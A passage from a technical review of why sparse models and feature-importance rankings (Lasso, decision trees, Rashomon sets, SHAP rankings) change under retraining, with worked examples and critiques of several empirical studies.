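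The proof also needs four assumptions about how the algorithm ranks candidate sets of weights. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, states them as follows:

- if two candidates both ignore a feature, changing that feature's values does not change which of them ranks higher;
- adding an example that a candidate predicts perfectly cannot lower its rank;
- adding a column of zeros leaves the ranking alone;
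- the order of the columns does not matter.

These conditions are mild, and ordinary and regularised regression satisfy them. The conclusion is that β is at least as large as the worst error the algorithm can make on a case whose true outcome is zero, after training on the worst possible data. More data does not reduce this lower bound, because the bad training set could be repeated.

In a numerical example of the proof's construction, a feature is +1 in half of 1,000 examples and −1 in the rest, and the outcome is exactly twice the feature. A second column copies the first. Lasso with a penalty of 0.3 gives the two columns a total weight of 1.7, and every split of that weight between them gives the same objective, so (1.7, 0) and (0, 1.7) are both optimal.

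If we add one example in which the columns differ, with values 0 and 5 and an outcome of 0, the weights (1.7, 0) predict it perfectly, so Lasso will return almost exactly those weights. If we then remove the example, (0, 1.7) is again an optimal answer, and it predicts 8.5 for the same case. Removing one example in 1,001 can therefore change the error on that case from 0 to 8.5, and the same would be true with a million examples.

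Ridge fitted to the same data gives coefficients of (0.87, 0.87) without the extra example and (0.90, 0.83) with it. Its predictions for the odd case, 4.35 without the example and 4.15 with it, are both poor, but the difference between them is small and goes to zero as the dataset grows.

A fixed rule for breaking ties would not make Lasso stable. If the software always picks the first column, the extra example can have its 5 in that column and its 0 in the other. If the software splits the weight equally between the tied columns, the error still changes from 4.25 to 0. Xu extends the result to other loss functions and shows that best-subset selection and several methods with absolute-value penalties also discard redundant features.

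### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it doesn't cover every method that produces sparse models. The elastic net sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its squared penalty still gives it a uniform stability of order 1/m. The theorem doesn't apply to the elastic net because it gives identical columns equal weights, and so doesn't meet the definition of sparsity used by Xu and his co-authors, which they regard as a weak one that any reasonably sparse method should meet. Removing duplicate features is what conflicts with uniform stability, so a stable explanation can be compact but can't always be minimal.

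The number β is also a maximum over every training set and every case, including a case in which two columns that had always matched take the values 0 and 5. K-nearest neighbours, one of Breiman's stable methods, does as badly on this measure. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that its uniform stability is only the trivial bound if the loss is the absolute error. On average it is very stable, because removing one of m examples changes the predicted class of a random case with probability at most k/m. An algorithm can therefore fail the uniform test even if its predictions rarely change in practice. The test is almost uninformative for a classifier that outputs only class labels. The loss is then either 0 or 1, so β must also be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same model whatever the data.

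The definition is also limited because it concerns loss, which makes it a form of predictive stability. In the proof, switching from one column to its copy affects the loss only because the proof adds a case in which the copies differ. On ordinary cases, Lasso could switch between the two features at every retraining with almost no change in its loss. The theorem identifies a real mechanism, but an auditor who wants to know how often a Lasso's chosen features change has to retrain it and count.

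Nor does instability in this sense make Lasso a bad predictor. In an earlier article, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove that its error converges to that of the best linear model as the data grow, provided the penalty shrinks slowly enough. They also show that Lasso (with the error left unsquared) solves a problem about noisy measurements. If an adversary may disturb each column of features X by a vector of length up to c, the worst error that weights w can suffer is

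‖y − Xw‖ + c Σ|wⱼ|,

which is Lasso's own objective. So Lasso is robust to noise in the features and unstable when an example is removed. There is no contradiction here, because the robustness guarantee limits the size of the error and holds whichever of two similar features carries the weight.

Xu also quotes experiments with support vector machines, classifiers that store some of their training examples. On the Pima medical dataset, the standard version kept 51.2% of the examples and had an error of 24.3%, while a version with an absolute-value penalty kept 4.9% and had an error of 24.6%. The error increased more on sonar data, from 15.9% to 20.3%, with a different setting. None of these experiments measured whether retraining would select the same examples.

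### Greedy splits

Like Lasso, a decision tree has to pick one feature over another, and it does so at every node. It can't share weight between features as ridge does, because each node holds only one test. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tree picks the test with the fewest errors. Among 100 patients, test A misclassifies 20 and test B misclassifies 21, so A goes at the root. Then two more patients are added, and B classifies both correctly while A gets both wrong. A now has 22 errors and B still has 21, so the retrained tree has B at the root.

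If Lasso exchanges one feature for a near-copy, the weights on unrelated features stay about the same. In a tree, the exchange affects everything below it. Suppose features A and B agree on 95% of patients and each sends half of them down either branch. Replacing A with B then replaces 5% of the patients in each branch. That is more than the 2–3% that could upset Breiman's trees, so if two features are nearly tied for a split within a branch, the choice between them may change. Each changed split then disturbs the next level. One extra patient could change so much of the lymphography tree in this way.

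Larger trees also have more splits where the first change can occur. If each split had a 10% chance of changing on retraining when the splits above it stayed the same, retraining would exactly reproduce a three-split tree 73% of the time and a 15-split tree 21% of the time. The true figure for the larger tree is probably lower, because each bottom split in a balanced tree of that size is chosen using only an eighth of the data. Shallow trees therefore have an advantage because they have fewer splits, chosen using more cases, but a one-split tree with two equally good candidates for the root would still be unstable.

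### When the same features come back

Under some conditions, feature selection settles on the right features as the sample grows. Two models that both find the right features have selected the same ones, so these conditions are enough to make selection reproducible in large samples.

The best-known condition for consistent feature selection is the irrepresentable condition. It holds if, for every irrelevant feature, regressing that feature on all the relevant ones gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1. Zhang (2009), in *On the Consistency of Feature Selection using Greedy Least Squares Regression*, showed that a greedy procedure that adds one feature at a time selects consistently under this condition, and that Lasso's condition is identical. Greedy selection is therefore not necessarily unstable, at least in linear regression.

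Even the pair of features with a correlation of 0.98 can satisfy this condition. If only the first affects the outcome, regressing the second on the first gives a coefficient of 0.98, just below 1. Lasso will then drop the second feature almost every time, but because 0.98 is so close to 1, this requires a large sample. With a penalty of 0.3 and normally distributed data, Lasso would still give the irrelevant feature a weight in about a third of samples of 100 cases and 9% of samples of 1,000, but almost never in samples of 10,000.

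When the condition fails, more data may not help. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features contribute equally to the outcome, and a third contributes nothing but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Those two correlations add up to 1.2, which makes the third feature more strongly correlated with the outcome than either real cause. A greedy procedure therefore picks it first, and does so more consistently as the sample grows.

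Features are easier to select when their effects are strong. *Stability and Risk Bounds of Iterative Hard Thresholding* (2022) analyses a method that repeatedly adjusts all the weights and then sets all but the k largest to zero. If the relevant features stand out clearly enough and the expected loss is strongly convex, the method's excess error falls roughly as k(log³n + log p)/n, with n examples and p candidate features. This is compatible with the sparsity theorem because that theorem allows any data, including data with two identical columns, where neither can stand out from the other.

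Analysts can rarely check such conditions, because they don't know which features are relevant. The conditions also make sense only if a small set of relevant features exists.

### Recoding the same data

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, question that last assumption for economics. Economists often estimate the effect of one variable on an outcome while adjusting for many others, called controls. Many now choose the controls with Lasso or a similar procedure. Kolesár and colleagues redid three published analyses using the same data but coding the controls differently. None of the recodings changes the ordinary least squares estimates.

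The choice of baseline category can affect Lasso. Suppose average outcomes are 10 in the North, 10 in the South and 15 in the West, and a regression needs one region as the baseline. If the baseline is the North, the weights are 0 for the South and 5 for the West. If it is the West, the weights are −5 for both other regions. The predictions are identical, but the second coding has two non-zero weights instead of one, and its Lasso penalty is twice as large. Ridge has the same problem here, because its penalty also doubles, from 25λ to 50λ.

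In a study of abortion and crime, there were about three trillion ways to choose which redundant columns to drop. Across a random sample of these choices, the estimated effect on property crime ranged from −0.137 to −0.054, with a standard error of about 0.045. In a study of wartime casualties and the jobs of Black workers in the American South, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657, a spread of more than three standard errors. In a study of moral values and voting, the estimates varied less, by a third to a half of a standard error. Kolesár and colleagues also varied the value subtracted from each control before computing powers and interactions. The estimated effect of abortion on violent crime then ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so its sign depended on the values subtracted.

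They followed a single coefficient and did not report which controls were selected. The selections must have carried different information, though, because these analyses end with least squares on the selected controls, which gives the same estimate for any selection that carries the same information. Dropping different redundant columns amounts to reordering the columns, so refitting the model on the same records, exported in a different order, could change the estimate.

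Even if one coding is sparse, most others will not be. Kolesár and colleagues calculate that if a single weight suffices in the right coding, the chance that a random rotation of 50 or more controls is even approximately sparse is roughly 10⁻²¹ or less. That is an extreme benchmark, since nobody chooses codings by random rotation. If most categories of a variable have the same effect, as in the regional example, most choices of baseline will give a sparse coding. But when Kolesár and colleagues tested seven outcomes as originally coded, they rejected sparsity for six, and for five of those they found no alternative coding that passed every test.

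They recommend ordinary least squares unless there are nearly as many controls as observations. They calculate that, under standard assumptions, selection can reduce the standard error to no less than about √(1 − p/n) times its least-squares value, where p is the number of controls and n is the number of observations. With a fifth as many controls as observations, that is a reduction of at most about 11%. They think the coding matters less for prediction, where errors can average out over many cases and the model's accuracy can be checked on a test sample.

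If features can substitute for one another, a single short list also hides how many other lists would have worked as well. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four features, where X₁ duplicates X₂ and X₃ duplicates X₄. Including both members of a pair would be redundant, so the paper proposes reporting all four combinations, (X₁, X₃), (X₁, X₄), (X₂, X₃) and (X₂, X₄), and telling the reader which features are substitutes. With ten such pairs, a procedure that returns only one model would leave out 1,023 equivalent ones.

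## Many equally accurate models and rankings that cannot stay fixed

Near-duplicate features are only one reason a dataset can have many equally accurate models. Two trees can also test unrelated features and misclassify different patients, yet have the same error rate. Breiman took this as a warning against drawing conclusions from any one model. Rudin and her co-workers see it as an opportunity, because a large set of accurate models probably includes some simple ones. But a simple model may also have many equally accurate alternatives in that set, and retraining could produce any of them.

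### The Rashomon set and its size

Breiman took the name "Rashomon" from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ },

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a small margin. If the best tree of depth four misclassifies 20% of the cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every depth-four tree with an error of up to 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. Both sizes are counts if the class is finite, and volumes in the space of coefficients for linear models.

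These sizes depend on what counts as a different model. If a dataset has one column for age in years and another for age in days, a linear model can divide its weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. In least-squares regression, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid whose half-width along each axis is √(θ/(s² + C)), where s measures how much the data vary in that direction and C is the ridge penalty. Redundant columns make some s equal to zero, so without a ridge penalty the set is infinitely large. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a "pattern" ratio, which treats models as identical if they make the same predictions on the data. This ratio suits a study of accuracy, but it would not count a switch from 3x₁ to 3x₂ as a change if the two columns are identical.

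### From many good models to a simple one

The argument compares a complex class of models, such as all linear models, with a simpler class inside it, such as scoring systems with a few whole-number coefficients.

Suppose at least one simple model comes within γ of the best complex model's error on the whole population. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

lowest training error in the simple class ≤ best true error in the complex class + γ + b√(ln(1/ε)/2n),

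where b is the largest possible loss and n the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04. If the simple class is also small, its training errors are a fair guide to its errors on new cases, so an analyst could search it alone and lose little. However, nobody can check the supposition, because it concerns the whole population.

If the simple models were a random draw from the complex ones, a large enough draw would probably include a near-best model. When 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-best, a draw of 526 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. When only 0.1% are near-best, a similar chance requires a draw of about 5,156. The random draw is an artificial assumption, because real simple models have a particular form and all of them could be poor.

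Their main theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every near-best complex model must have a simple model within distance δ, and the loss must be smooth enough that moving a distance δ changes the error by at most Kδ. Suppose θ is 0.05 and Kδ is 0.02. A complex model whose error is 0.03 above the minimum then has a simple neighbour whose error is at most 0.05 above the minimum, which is still in the Rashomon set. If the set has room for several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a different simple model, so the theorem guarantees at least as many accurate simple models as there are balls.

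Approximation theory shows that some simple classes of functions come close enough to more complex ones. For example, a function that takes only N different values can come within 1/(2N) of any function whose values lie between 0 and 1, so ten values are enough to come within 0.05. But the regions where it takes each value can have any shape, and a decision tree might need far more than ten leaves to represent them. So a model that is simple in this sense may still be too large for a person to read.

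Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling trees of depth seven, then trained five standard algorithms, including logistic regression, CART and random forests. Where the ratio was large, all five had similar accuracy, within about five percentage points, and did about as well on new data as on training data. "Large" here means about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, compared with 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less for a small ratio. But the algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios, possibly because highly correlated features artificially lower the measured ratio. Similar results from several algorithms are therefore a useful hint that a simple model will do, but not proof that the Rashomon set is large.

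### How noise adds good models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why Rashomon ratios are often large for data on health, lending and criminal justice. Their answer is that such outcomes are partly random. Whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which the records can't show. The argument has four steps:

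1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the model's error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.19.
2. Higher variance widens the likely gap between training error and error on new cases. The main term in their bound on this gap is √(2σ² ln(|R|/δ)/n), where σ² is the largest loss variance among the near-best models, |R| is the number of those models and δ is the allowed probability of failure.
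3. The analyst notices the gap in validation and chooses a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower CART trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is near-best, because each extra level of a tree adds bad trees faster than good ones.

They prove the fourth step for full trees on yes-or-no features under two main assumptions. Every leaf of every near-best tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and some features must be too uninformative to produce a near-best tree on their own. In calculations on 14 datasets for trees and six for linear models, the share of good models, or of good patterns of predictions, fell as the class became more complex. For ridge regression, they prove directly that adding noise to the features raises the ratio, because the noise acts like a heavier penalty.

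A higher ratio does not necessarily mean more near-best models, though. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shallow trees are near-best, as are 5,000 of a million deeper ones. Switching to the shallow trees raises the ratio from 0.5% to 5% but cuts the number of near-best trees by 99%. This part of the argument explains why simple models do well on noisy data, but it gives no reason to expect them to be less stable than complex ones.

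A second experiment is more directly relevant to stability because it kept the model class the same. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed all the near-best sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of such trees rose with the noise. Their predictions also diverged more on most of the datasets, but not on two that were probably noisy already.

The theory behind this second result is weaker. It gives only an upper limit on how often two near-best models disagree, averaged over their distinct patterns of predictions. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is 13% of cases when the best model's error is 5%, and 45% when its error is 30%. Noise therefore permits more disagreement but does not guarantee it. The researchers acknowledge that they have no lower bound and that most support for the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets comes from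 experiments.

### Existence without uniqueness

Rudin restated the argument in 2025 as a reply to what Breiman called the Occam dilemma, the conflict between simplicity and accuracy. She argues that the conflict generally disappears if there is enough noise to produce many good models and if simple functions can approximate complex ones well enough. Her example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from extremely noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression on these data.

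She limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the features do not determine the outcome. Image recognition has little noise, because the contents of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair. Problems with little noise may have fewer equally good models, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. She also thinks that many noisy problems need a model somewhat more complex than a linear one.

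When more models fit the data equally well, an accurate simple model is more likely to exist but less likely to be unique. The 2019 theorem guarantees one accurate simple model if the Rashomon set has room for one ball of radius δ, and 50 different ones if it has room for 50. A problem with little noise may have fewer equally accurate models, but perhaps no simple one among them. Rudin agrees with Breiman that when many models fit equally well, analysts can't tell which variables produced the data, and she does not claim that the simple model an analyst finds is the right one. She recommends measuring variable importance with methods that don't depend on a single model.

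The theorems are all conditional. Semenova and her co-authors proved that accurate simple models exist if the complex class has a large Rashomon set and the other conditions hold. Experiments, mostly on tables of modest size, are the basis for inferring that everyday datasets meet those conditions. Neither paper tests whether retraining will move from one rival model to another, so that is a further inference. The Rashomon set is defined for one fixed dataset, whereas stability depends on which member of the set the algorithm picks when the data change. Ridge regression, for example, has infinitely many near-best models, yet its chosen solution moves only slightly.

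### Faithful, stable and complete

Rankings of features have a similar problem, whatever the size of the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider an importance score φⱼ(f) for each feature j in a model f, such as the average absolute SHAP value. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

- faithful: it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f);
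- stable: it is the same for every model f;
- complete: it places one feature above the other in every pair.

"Complete" has a different meaning here from the completeness of a circuit, and "stable" is stricter than usual, since it allows no change at all. The proof assumes that for any two collinear features j and k there are models f and f′ that score them in opposite orders, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). It then takes four lines:

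1. A complete ranking places one of the two features first, say j.
2. A stable ranking also places j first for f′.
3. A ranking faithful to f′ places k first.
4. No ranking can place each feature above the other, so no ranking has all three properties.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. This core result assumes only that the two opposed models exist, a condition they call the Rashomon property.

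The theorem follows almost entirely from that assumption, and as they define it, it doesn't require either model to be accurate. A flexible class will usually contain some inaccurate model that reverses the order of two features, even if they are uncorrelated. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if retraining would produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues give a good reason to expect this when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the population unchanged. Swapping them inside any model then gives another model with the same true error and the two features' scores swapped. They also conclude that random training will produce each order half the time, but this requires exact ties to have zero probability, for which they offer only an informal argument.

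Few real features are exactly interchangeable. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, the chance that a retrained model ranks the weaker feature first is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of −Δ/σ. This is 50% when Δ is zero, 31% when Δ is half of σ, and 2% when Δ is twice σ. The claim in the paper's abstract that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore true only when Δ is zero. Among 674 correlated pairs for which Δ was less than half of σ, the formula predicted an average of 40%, but the measured rate was 18%. The formula was much more accurate for larger gaps.

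A reversal can also be trivial. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate features, ridge regression reversed their order but barely changed their weights. A reversal matters more when the model divides credit more unequally between the features.

### How unequally models divide the credit

Caraker and colleagues measure this inequality by dividing the favoured feature's score by the score of another feature in the same collinear group. Both the results and the support for them differ greatly by type of model.

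| Model | Ratio at correlation ρ | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | infinite | assumes that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each group |
| Boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²) | computer-checked derivation from assumed numbers of splits |
| Random forest of T trees | 1 plus a term of order 1/√T | informal argument |
| Neural network | no general formula | depends on the architecture |

In boosting, the feature chosen for the first split captures the signal that the two features share. The other feature can then contribute only the part of its variance that the first doesn't explain, a fraction 1 − ρ². Later trees fit the remaining errors, so the first feature keeps its advantage. Caraker and colleagues assume that over T trees the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), and that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. Dividing one count by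 the other gives the formula in the table. Lean verifies this derivation, but not whether real boosted trees behave as assumed.

The researchers' own measurements suggest that XGBoost doesn't follow the formula. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a ratio of 10.3, but XGBoost produced ratios of 2.2 with one-split trees, 1.3 with trees of depth three and 2.0 with depth six. The researchers therefore propose 1/(1 − αρ²), with α about 2/π for one-split trees, because a single split captures at most that fraction of the variance of a normally distributed feature. This version fits the one-split trees much better, but it can never exceed 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.8, so it loses the original formula's unlimited growth.

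The Lasso result also depends on the strong assumption that Lasso drops one of the two correlated features, as it did with the near-duplicates. The ratio of their weights is infinite only in that case. Suppose instead that two features correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.6 with the outcome. With a penalty of 0.3, Lasso gives both a weight of (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.2, so the ratio is 1. Caraker and colleagues did not run experiments to test their Lasso and random forest results.

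A random forest grows its trees independently, so a feature that ranks first in one tree has no advantage in the next. As trees accumulate, interchangeable features get more equal importance scores. However many trees the forest has, refitting it to a new sample is as likely to put one of two such features first as the other, so its scores may be reproducible even though its ranking is not.

### How often rankings change

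To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. The models for each dataset differed only in their seed, which determined the 80% of rows and features each tree could use. The researchers called a pair of features unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) ordered the pair differently from the majority. If exactly three did, two models picked at random would order the pair differently 27% of the time.

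In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable. The survey counted such pairs anywhere in the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature". Unstable pairs appeared in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 40 of the 43 others, partly because datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable.

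Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, since 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% would cross the threshold 7.5% of the time. If such pairs were independent, a dataset with 30 of them would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

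The researchers looked more closely at the breast tumour data mentioned earlier. Its 30 features form 435 pairs, and 162 of these (37%) were unstable across 50 XGBoost models. The researchers point out that this result is confounded because the data were split into training and test cases differently for each model. The SHAP values therefore came from different patients and could differ even if the models did not. When all the models shared the same training and test cases, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable.

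Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference of 60 pairs to the changing test cases. However, the second experiment also kept the training cases fixed, so some of the difference may be a real effect of retraining on new data. A further comparison changed one source of variation at a time. There were 67 unstable pairs when only XGBoost's random subsampling changed, and 45 when each model instead received a different 80% of the rows. With the same rows and no subsampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings, as expected from a deterministic algorithm.

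Stability also depends on the explanation method. In the same test, 91% of the pairs were unstable with permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled, compared with 41% with SHAP. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation importance, which suggests a common cause in the models or the data.

High correlation alone did not make a ranking unstable. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, changed places in 48% of comparisons. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. A set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, had no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 in that data, but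 age contributed about three times as much to the predictions.

Unstable rankings can have serious consequences when someone has to act on the top-ranked feature. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real borrowers, because the researchers built the correlations into the data.

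A lender could avoid the problem by giving up completeness and reporting salary and bonus as tied. Averaging the scores over many retrained models would produce roughly the same result. The explanation would be more stable but longer, since it has to name both features. A lender that insists on a single reason must either change it when retraining reverses the order or keep one that no longer matches the new model.

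## Resampling experiments on simple and complex models

Whether a lender's stated reason changes in practice depends on how much real models change when retrained. Researchers have measured this change by fitting the same kind of model many times to overlapping samples of a dataset and comparing the explanations. Their results seem contradictory at first. Linear models were the most stable in some experiments and random forests in others. Higher accuracy sometimes went with lower stability, sometimes with higher stability, and sometimes with neither.

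### A trade-off between stability and accuracy

Guidotti and Ruggieri reported a trade-off in 2018. They used ten public datasets, ranging from 208 sonar readings to 581,012 records of forest cover, and randomly divided each into ten parts. They trained a model on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They repeated this five times, producing 50 models for each combination of dataset, algorithm and data preparation method. Any two of the 50 training sets shared about 90% of their cases.

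The seven algorithms were CART and C4.5 for trees, FOIL and CPAR for sets of if-then rules, and ordinary least squares, ridge and Lasso for linear models. Guidotti and Ruggieri measured stability mainly by correlating 0/1 vectors that record only which features each model uses. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

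Linear models ranked highest for stability and decision trees lowest. The accuracy ranking was roughly the reverse, with trees and rule sets ahead of linear models. Guidotti and Ruggieri concluded that stability and accuracy are "contrasting objectives". They also found that more stable models overfitted less, as measured by the drop in F1 score from training to test data. This is consistent with the link Bousquet and Elisseeff drew between stability and generalisation.

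Part of the accuracy gap in this trade-off comes from fitting the linear models to class labels coded as whole numbers. This is workable with two classes, but three of the ten datasets have more. In the soybean data, which has 19 classes, a linear model treats class 10 as halfway between classes 1 and 19, although the numbering is arbitrary. Logistic regression, which is designed for classification, might have narrowed the gap.

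The trees may also have been large, because CART's default settings put no limit on depth and allow leaves with a single case. On the larger datasets, it could grow trees with thousands of nodes. Such trees are too large to be read in practice, and their instability is poor evidence about the short trees that people read.

### Why ridge and Lasso scored so well

The stability half of the trade-off has even weaker support, because Guidotti and Ruggieri counted a feature as used if its coefficient was nonzero. Ridge and ordinary least squares keep nearly every feature, so even large changes in their coefficients would not affect the score. When the two models being compared both use every feature, the correlation formula gives 0/0, and the analyst has to set the value to 1 by convention. These two methods therefore rank highest almost entirely because of how stability was defined. Among the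 linear models, those that used more features tended to be more stable, as one would expect from this definition.

Lasso does select features, but its default penalty of 1 in scikit-learn, the software they used, is very heavy for this task. Lasso keeps no features unless at least one has a covariance with the outcome above that penalty. An outcome coded 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its covariance with a standardised feature is also at most 0.5, and Lasso would drop every standardised feature.

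Without standardisation, whether Lasso keeps a variable can depend on its units. Suppose age has a standard deviation of 14 years and a correlation of 0.25 with an outcome whose standard deviation is 0.4. The covariance is 1.4 if age is recorded in years, which is enough for age to enter the model, but only 0.14 if it is recorded in decades, which is not. In the sonar data, where all readings lie between 0 and 1, Lasso should keep no variables at this setting, with or without standardisation, so its 50 models would be identical and useless.

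Guidotti and Ruggieri also compared the order of the linear models' coefficients using Kendall's tau, and found that Lasso was generally more stable than ridge. They attribute this to Lasso's smaller number of features. For example, suppose the same two of ten features always rank first and second in both models. Ridge gives the other eight weights near zero, in random order. Of the 45 pairs of features it ranks, the 17 that include a leading feature always agree, and the other 28 cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 17/45 = 0.38. Lasso keeps only the two leading features and leaves the other eight tied at zero. The usual version of tau for tied data ignores the 28 pairs among those eight, so Lasso scores 1.

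The penalties were also far from equivalent. Scikit-learn applies ridge's penalty to the total squared error and Lasso's to half the mean squared error. With 1,000 cases, a ridge penalty of 1 therefore corresponds to only 0.001 on the scale of the earlier example with two near-duplicate features. In that example, a penalty of 0.3 cut the gap between the two weights from 0.50 under ordinary least squares to 0.03, but a penalty of 0.001 would have cut it only to 0.48. This is consistent with Guidotti and Ruggieri's finding that ridge behaved like ordinary least squares. They compared a very strong Lasso with a ridge model that had hardly any penalty, so their results don't show how a well-tuned ridge would have done.

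### More data improves both

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, reported nearly the opposite, that more accurate models gave better explanations. For each of 25 yes-or-no classification datasets, they set aside 30% of the data for testing and trained models on smaller and smaller shares of the rest, which lowered accuracy. At each share, they drew 200 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) and compared the resulting feature rankings.

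They compared the size of coefficients in logistic regression, the fitted curves of an explainable boosting machine, and several scores for random forests and XGBoost, including SHAP. Their main stability measure was a version of Kendall's tau that covers the top ten features and gives most weight to the first few places. A second measure was the share of samples that produced the most common top three. This share is an upper bound on the chance of finding the true top three, since the true list can't occur more often than the most common one. The bound is loose because a method that always returned the same wrong three features would score 1.

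Both measures rose with accuracy. XGBoost with SHAP gave the most stable rankings of features for the model as a whole when F1 was between 0.5 and 0.65, while logistic regression gave the most stable rankings when F1 was above 0.8. Liu and Udell therefore advise analysts to use the simpler method if every model predicts well, and XGBoost with SHAP if none does.

But they varied accuracy by varying the amount of training data, which also affects stability directly. In the example of two near-duplicate features, a larger sample made swaps much rarer but hardly changed the model's predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more data improves both accuracy and stability, but much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models trained on the same data has the more stable explanation.

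The advice about logistic regression has a separate weakness, which is that part of the model's advantage may come from a difference in datasets. Liu and Udell sorted results by each model's own F1 score, so logistic regression entered the top group only on datasets that a linear model fits well, while XGBoost could also enter it on harder ones.

### Gan and colleagues' test of accuracy

Gan and colleagues tested the claim without changing the amount of data. They used 13 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets, which ranged from 71 samples with 4,088 genetic measurements to tens of thousands of blog posts. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, then compared the 100 resulting feature rankings by the average overlap of their top ten features.

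The models were Lasso, ridge, linear support vector machines, single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and a neural network with two hidden layers. Gan and colleagues chose the penalties for Lasso and ridge by cross-validation but left the trees at their default size. They ranked features by coefficient size for linear models and by impurity score for trees and forests, which measures how much the splits on each feature improved the separation of cases. They also applied permutation importance and Shapley values to several of the models. For the neural network, they used a group of methods that trace its output back to its inputs.

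No method was the most stable on every dataset. Ridge logistic regression had an average overlap of 0.81 on PANCAN, a dataset of gene activity in tumours, but 0.22 on DNase, which also has more features than cases. Averaged over the datasets, impurity scores and permutation importance, both computed on random forests, were the most stable in classification and regression. Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable.

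Gan and colleagues first compared methods on the same dataset to see whether accuracy was linked to the stability of their rankings. They found a significant link, positive or negative, on only four of the 26 datasets: Statlog and Amphibians in classification, and Bike and Riboflavin in regression. The link on Riboflavin arose because the network methods scored almost zero on both accuracy and stability. They then compared each method's results across datasets and found no significant link for any method.

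Some of these tests had little chance of finding a link with accuracy. Methods that explain the same forest necessarily have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't account for any difference between them. Across datasets, each method has at most 13 data points, and the p-values were all 1 after correction for multiple tests. If the correction covered 13 methods, this means only that every correlation was below about 0.5. In regression, all the fitted slopes were positive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share the same datasets. "No dependable link" is a fairer summary than the abstract's "no association".

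Predictions, by contrast, were significantly more stable for the more accurate methods in 11 of the 13 classification datasets. This is partly arithmetic, since two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, but such models can still give different explanations. Linear support vector machines and ridge-penalised logistic regression agreed on about 92% of predictions, but the average overlap between their top features was only 0.34.

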